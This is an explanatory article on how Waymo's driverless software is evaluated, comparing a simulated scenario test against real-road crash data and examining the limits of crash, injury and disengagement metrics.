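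To pass the test, Waymo's software must do at least as well as the model driver on both collisions and likely serious injuries. It must do so in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and also for vehicles and for vulnerable road users overall, so good results with cars can't make up for bad results with pedestrians. The software passed a test of more than 13,000 scenarios before the driverless service opened in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues don't report how many collisions it had. They also don't weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so the test can't produce a crash rate.

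Waymo tries to avoid overstating how well its software drives in simulation. Simulated software could finish its calculations unrealistically early, so Waymo delays each module by the 95th percentile of its running time on the road. It also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with soft mannequins and requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. This check can catch a simulator that produces too few collisions, but one that produces far too many would also pass. The check also covers only soft targets that a car can hit safely.

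In a second check, Waymo simulated what would have happened if test drivers had not taken over on the road. It reviewed 419 of the simulated collisions in which another road user had started the conflict. A quarter of them (106) involved situations missing from the scenario collection, often a vehicle leaving a parking space or driveway in an unusual way. Waymo added scenarios to cover them.

The collision count can also rise when a policy drives more carefully. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version braked early and hard where the previous one had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new version had more simulated collisions but still met the standard, and Waymo judged its behaviour more conservative.

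### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo reports on its safety data page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison excludes freeways and includes crashes regardless of fault.

| Crash type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
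|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

The first two rows of counts follow from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation on Waymo's crash counts that treats the human figures as exact. They reflect random variation in Waymo's counts but not errors in the comparison, such as any error in the correction for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

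Researchers outside Waymo reached a similar conclusion with less data in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They read federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The mileage data still come from Waymo, the only operator that publishes enough for such a comparison.

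Waymo's software passed its simulated test and went on to crash less often than human drivers on real roads, so the two results are consistent. But they don't show how accurately the simulation predicts crashes. The simulated test compares the software with a model driver who is always attentive, while the road comparison includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo's software has also changed since 2022. And the company has good reason not to put software that fails the test on the road without a driver, so there is no road record for failing software to compare with. Waymo could test the simulation better by publishing a predicted crash rate for each version before release and the actual rate afterwards.

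The two also count collisions differently. The simulated collision metric leaves out crashes where the Waymo car is stationary or the only impact is to its rear. Of the 64 police-reportable crashes that Teoh and colleagues found, 28 (44%) occurred while the Waymo car was stopped. Kusano and colleagues argue that the exclusion doesn't affect the comparison, because the model driver would have the same collision. That may not be true if the Waymo car stops somewhere the model driver wouldn't. Kusano and colleagues also leave out the risk that a car swerves or stops to avoid one vehicle and is then hit by another.

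### Do driverless cars get hit from behind because they are timid?

Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with an expected 17% for human drivers. In most of the police-reportable front-to-rear crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 such two-vehicle crashes and two in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found a similar imbalance across driverless operators. In rear-end crashes with an injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars were hit by another vehicle about eight times as often as they hit one. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one.

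This ratio could be lopsided because driverless cars run into other vehicles less often or because they brake unexpectedly, and the rates per mile support the first explanation more strongly. Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, although the interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. Unexpected braking may still cause some of the crashes from behind, but there is no sign that Waymo cars are hit this way more often than human drivers are.

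Other types of crash show more of a hint of caution. Jang found that the driverless car was stationary in 65% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. In crashes where one vehicle turned into another's path, the figures were 42% and 5%. Stopping may have made these impacts milder or left the car in the way. Rerunning the crashes in simulation with the car still moving could help to distinguish these effects.

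In simulation, the usual at-fault collision rate would miss most of these crashes. The total collision rate would include them, and the ego vehicle's hardest braking before each impact would help show whether the braking had surprised the driver behind.

### Cars that block the road

Waymo suspended its Atlanta service when its robotaxis had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). A suspended service drives no miles and has no crashes, so the suspension leaves the crash rate per mile unchanged. In simulation, the same weakness would show up in route completion or the number of times the car became blocked, but only if the test included flooded roads.

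An older case involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023. *Behavioral Safety Assessment* cites reports that its cars blocked intersections in San Francisco and severely disrupted traffic. In simulation, blocked events per kilometre and the delay to other vehicles would both have shown this problem.

Crash statistics would also be slow to show that a fleet had become more assertive, because most forced braking ends without a crash and some of the crashes it does cause aren't counted. If a robotaxi cuts in and the driver behind brakes and swerves into a third car without touching the robotaxi, Waymo's comparison excludes the crash, because police data on human drivers don't include vehicles that made no contact. In simulation, the cut-in would show up in the braking of the car behind.

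### Miles per collision

A real-world collision rate depends on counting rules as much as a simulated one does. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 159 of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from several companies were possibly serious enough for a person to report. Counting all 736 gives a collision rate more than four times as high as counting only those 159. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported crashes, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

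Towing doesn't separate minor crashes from serious ones either, because operators often tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is light. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car needed a tow and 159 in which the other party did.

Injury rates have a different problem, which is that a driverless car may have nobody inside to be hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty. In Jang's data, 28% of the more serious driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% for human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44% when the car had passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars probably don't account for most of Waymo's overall advantage, because its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82% below the human rate, and that rate depends less on who is inside.

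The choice between miles per crash and crashes per mile also matters. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate when it starts from 250,000, but cuts it by a quarter when it starts from 750,000.

### Miles per disengagement

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. Distance per disengagement is an appealing measure because disengagements are much more common than crashes, but it depends heavily on the test driver. Suppose two people each test the same car for 10,000 kilometres, and each prevents one crash. If the nervous one takes over ten times and the relaxed one twice, the car scores 1,000 kilometres per disengagement with the first and 5,000 with the second.

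A company can also improve its disengagement rate by testing on easier roads or telling its test drivers to wait longer before they intervene. An overly cautious car may score well because a test driver has little reason to take over while it waits safely at a junction. A driverless car has nobody on board to disengage it. Waymo's driverless cars can get help from remote staff, but neither a crash rate nor a disengagement rate shows how often they need it.

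Simulating what would have happened without each takeover makes disengagement data more useful. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* includes simulated collisions alongside real ones. In one simulated collision, a lorry fails to stop at a stop sign, and the Waymo car brakes fully but slows only from 44 to 31 mph. Whether the crash would really have happened depends on what the lorry driver would have done next, which is an assumption in the simulator. A disengagement rate corrected this way is therefore not an independent check on the simulator.
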